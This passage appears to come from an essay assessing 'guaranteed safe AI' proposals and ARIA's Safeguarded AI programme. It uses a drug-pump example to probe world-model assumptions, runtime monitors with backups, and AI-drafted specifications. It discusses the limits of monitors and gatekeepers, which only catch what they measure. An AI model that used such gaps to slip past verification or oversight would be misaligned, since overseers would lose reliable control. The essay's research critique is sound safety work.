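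Such a proof would be useful, but the rules for building bridges deserve trust because people have seen which bridges stand and which fall. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood bridges better. Medicine has similar experience with common drugs. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than today's, so a proof about one of them would need much better evidence for its world model than Omohundro's comparison provides.

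Another reply is to make the model conservative. If the hospital assumes that clearance may be as low as 0.5 litres an hour, it can keep the same guarantee by reducing the maximum rate from 40 to 10 milligrams an hour. The patient with failing kidneys is now safe. But if the drug worked only above 5 milligrams per litre, the pump could not treat a patient with a clearance of 4, because her concentration would never rise above 2.5. Somebody also has to know that 0.5 is low enough, which the proof cannot establish.

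Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For hourly steps over three days, n is 72. If ε is 0.001, the guarantee is at least 93%, but if ε is 0.01, it falls below 50%. The formula shows how much the guarantee depends on ε, but the value of ε has to come from measurements of real patients. A patient who starts outside the model stays outside it, so for the kidney patients it makes more sense to estimate the proportion of patients outside the model than an hourly rate.

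They have two more general answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them more likely to be true. A trial on real patients also assumes, for example, that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but it might reveal an allergy that nobody had thought to put in a model.

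The second answer is that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, people must be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. This argument seems weak because a dangerous system might need to understand only the part of the world it exploits, while a safety model has to include everything the system could harm. The dangerous system's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody could read or audit.

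### Monitoring the assumptions during use

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. They also suggest approving the system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. These suggestions would help the pump's patients considerably.

If the hospital lets the pump run for eight hours and then requires a blood test, the pump can deliver at most 320 milligrams before the test, or 16 milligrams per litre in 20 litres of fluid. The specification therefore holds for those eight hours even if the patient's kidneys remove none of the drug, so the assumption about clearance is no longer necessary. Two other assumptions remain. A patient who arrived from another ward with 10 milligrams per litre already in his blood could reach 26, but a blood test beforehand would reveal this. A child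 with only 10 litres of fluid could reach 32, so the hospital would have to exclude small children or give them a lower limit.

The test at eight hours can also show that a patient does not fit the model. At the maximum rate, a patient with a clearance of 2 would have a concentration of about 11, while the man with a clearance of 1 would have about 13. His result is too high for anyone in the model, and it arrives almost six hours before he would pass the limit. The check is independent because the laboratory measures his blood without using the model. It will fail if the laboratory's margin of error is larger than the gap between 11 and 13.

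A high result could mean that the patient's kidneys are failing, that someone fitted a double-strength bag, or that the sample is contaminated, and the result alone does not show which. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out that a monitor can detect that a system no longer meets its requirements but cannot determine how to respond. They also say that existing monitoring methods were not designed to recognise when a model has stopped describing the system or its surroundings, and that it is unclear how to verify the model of the world that an autonomous system builds.

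Stopping the pump may harm a patient who depends on the drug. Dalrymple and colleagues note the same problem with a self-driving car, which cannot safely switch off its controller on the road. The backup has to bring the car or the patient to a safe state, and its designers need evidence for their assumptions too. They can make that evidence easier to gather by giving the backup a simpler task that relies on fewer assumptions.

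Monitors also detect only what somebody has set them to measure. Farrell and colleagues report that the monitors on the robot arm for catching space debris could detect faults that engineers had deliberately introduced, which is good evidence that monitors can find departures from written requirements. But an allergic patient could have the expected concentration of the drug throughout, and the pump's monitor would report nothing.

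### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

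In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*). Six more teams were to study how specifications and verification could reflect society's values, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

Dalrymple then cancelled a planned machine-learning research phase of the programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

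Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, later succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on the tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that control physical processes, but allowed the first-round projects to finish. It has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

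This work has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, which built formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Software is also easier to model than a patient, because people wrote it and can describe it exactly. The change of scope therefore makes success more likely, but success would give a hospital little evidence about whether its world model covers its patients.

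Cybersecurity still requires a world model, including a description of what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. According to ARIA, the 2026 call for projects had one track for building verified components and another for adversarial evaluation. People who try to break a component can independently check the description of the attacker if ARIA lets them use methods that the description leaves out.

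The programme's most detailed account of learning from practitioners is about pharmaceutical supply chains. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for AI. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what a model should include. ARIA says the team validated these uses, but it gives no figures for how well the models predict what happens in a real supply chain. The team could test this by giving a model the orders and stock levels from a year not used to build it, then comparing the predicted shortages with the actual ones.

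Ammann recognises that as AI produces more of the proofs, people's trust will depend more on "the specs and surrounding assumptions". She proposes tools that help people express what they want and that reveal unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also proposes research on how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks. Her plan reports no results from this work yet. She also accepts another of Dickson's objections, that someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it describes the machine in front of them.

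### When AI writes the first draft

Writing a world model by hand is slow, so both Dalrymple and colleagues and ARIA want AI systems to help. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for a £14.2 million funding call, gives the example of AI assistants that help people write and review world models and safety specifications. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon transform modelling and specification. Dalrymple's stated reason for changing the programme is consistent with Dickson's view on proofs. It does not refute Dickson's doubt about modelling and specification, because a system that is good at proofs may still leave out the kidney patients.

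Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to find errors in a draft specification, but report no experiments on how well they work. One is to have AI look for situations in which two candidate specifications give different answers. Suppose a doctor says that a drug's concentration "should stay below 20". One draft forbids any moment above 20, and another forbids a daily average above 20. If a patient spends 6 hours at 30 and 18 hours at 10, the average is 15, so the first draft forbids this and the second allows it. The doctor can tell from this case which draft she meant, even if she cannot read either formula. But the search will not reveal an omission that both drafts share, such as ignoring allergies.

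Another method is to translate a formal statement into ordinary language and back, and look for changes. This can reveal a careless translation, but not a misunderstanding that survives both steps. If the doctor gives the minimum clearance as 2 and means litres per hour for every 70 kilograms of body weight, the AI may write "2 litres per hour". The English version and the second formula will then contain the same error. For a patient who weighs 35 kilograms, the doctor's minimum is 1 litre per hour, so the draft model is wrong for her even though the two formulas match.

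For mathematics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a translation system on its own successful translations. A formal statement would count as a correct translation if a machine could prove it and it helped to prove other statements, as the original did. The second condition helps to exclude mistranslations that are trivially true, but a rule for a drug pump has no comparable set of related theorems to test it against.

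One proposal is to test a learned world model partly by whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. This is a sensible test for a system trained only on measurements. It is less independent when a language model drafts the world model, because the language model may have learned the published models during training and could repeat their omissions. For example, if the published studies of a drug left out people with kidney disease, a draft for a pump that delivers the drug may leave them out too and still agree with the literature. A better test is to have the draft predict drug concentrations for recent patients at the hospital that will use the pump, including those with failing kidneys, and compare the predictions with their blood tests.
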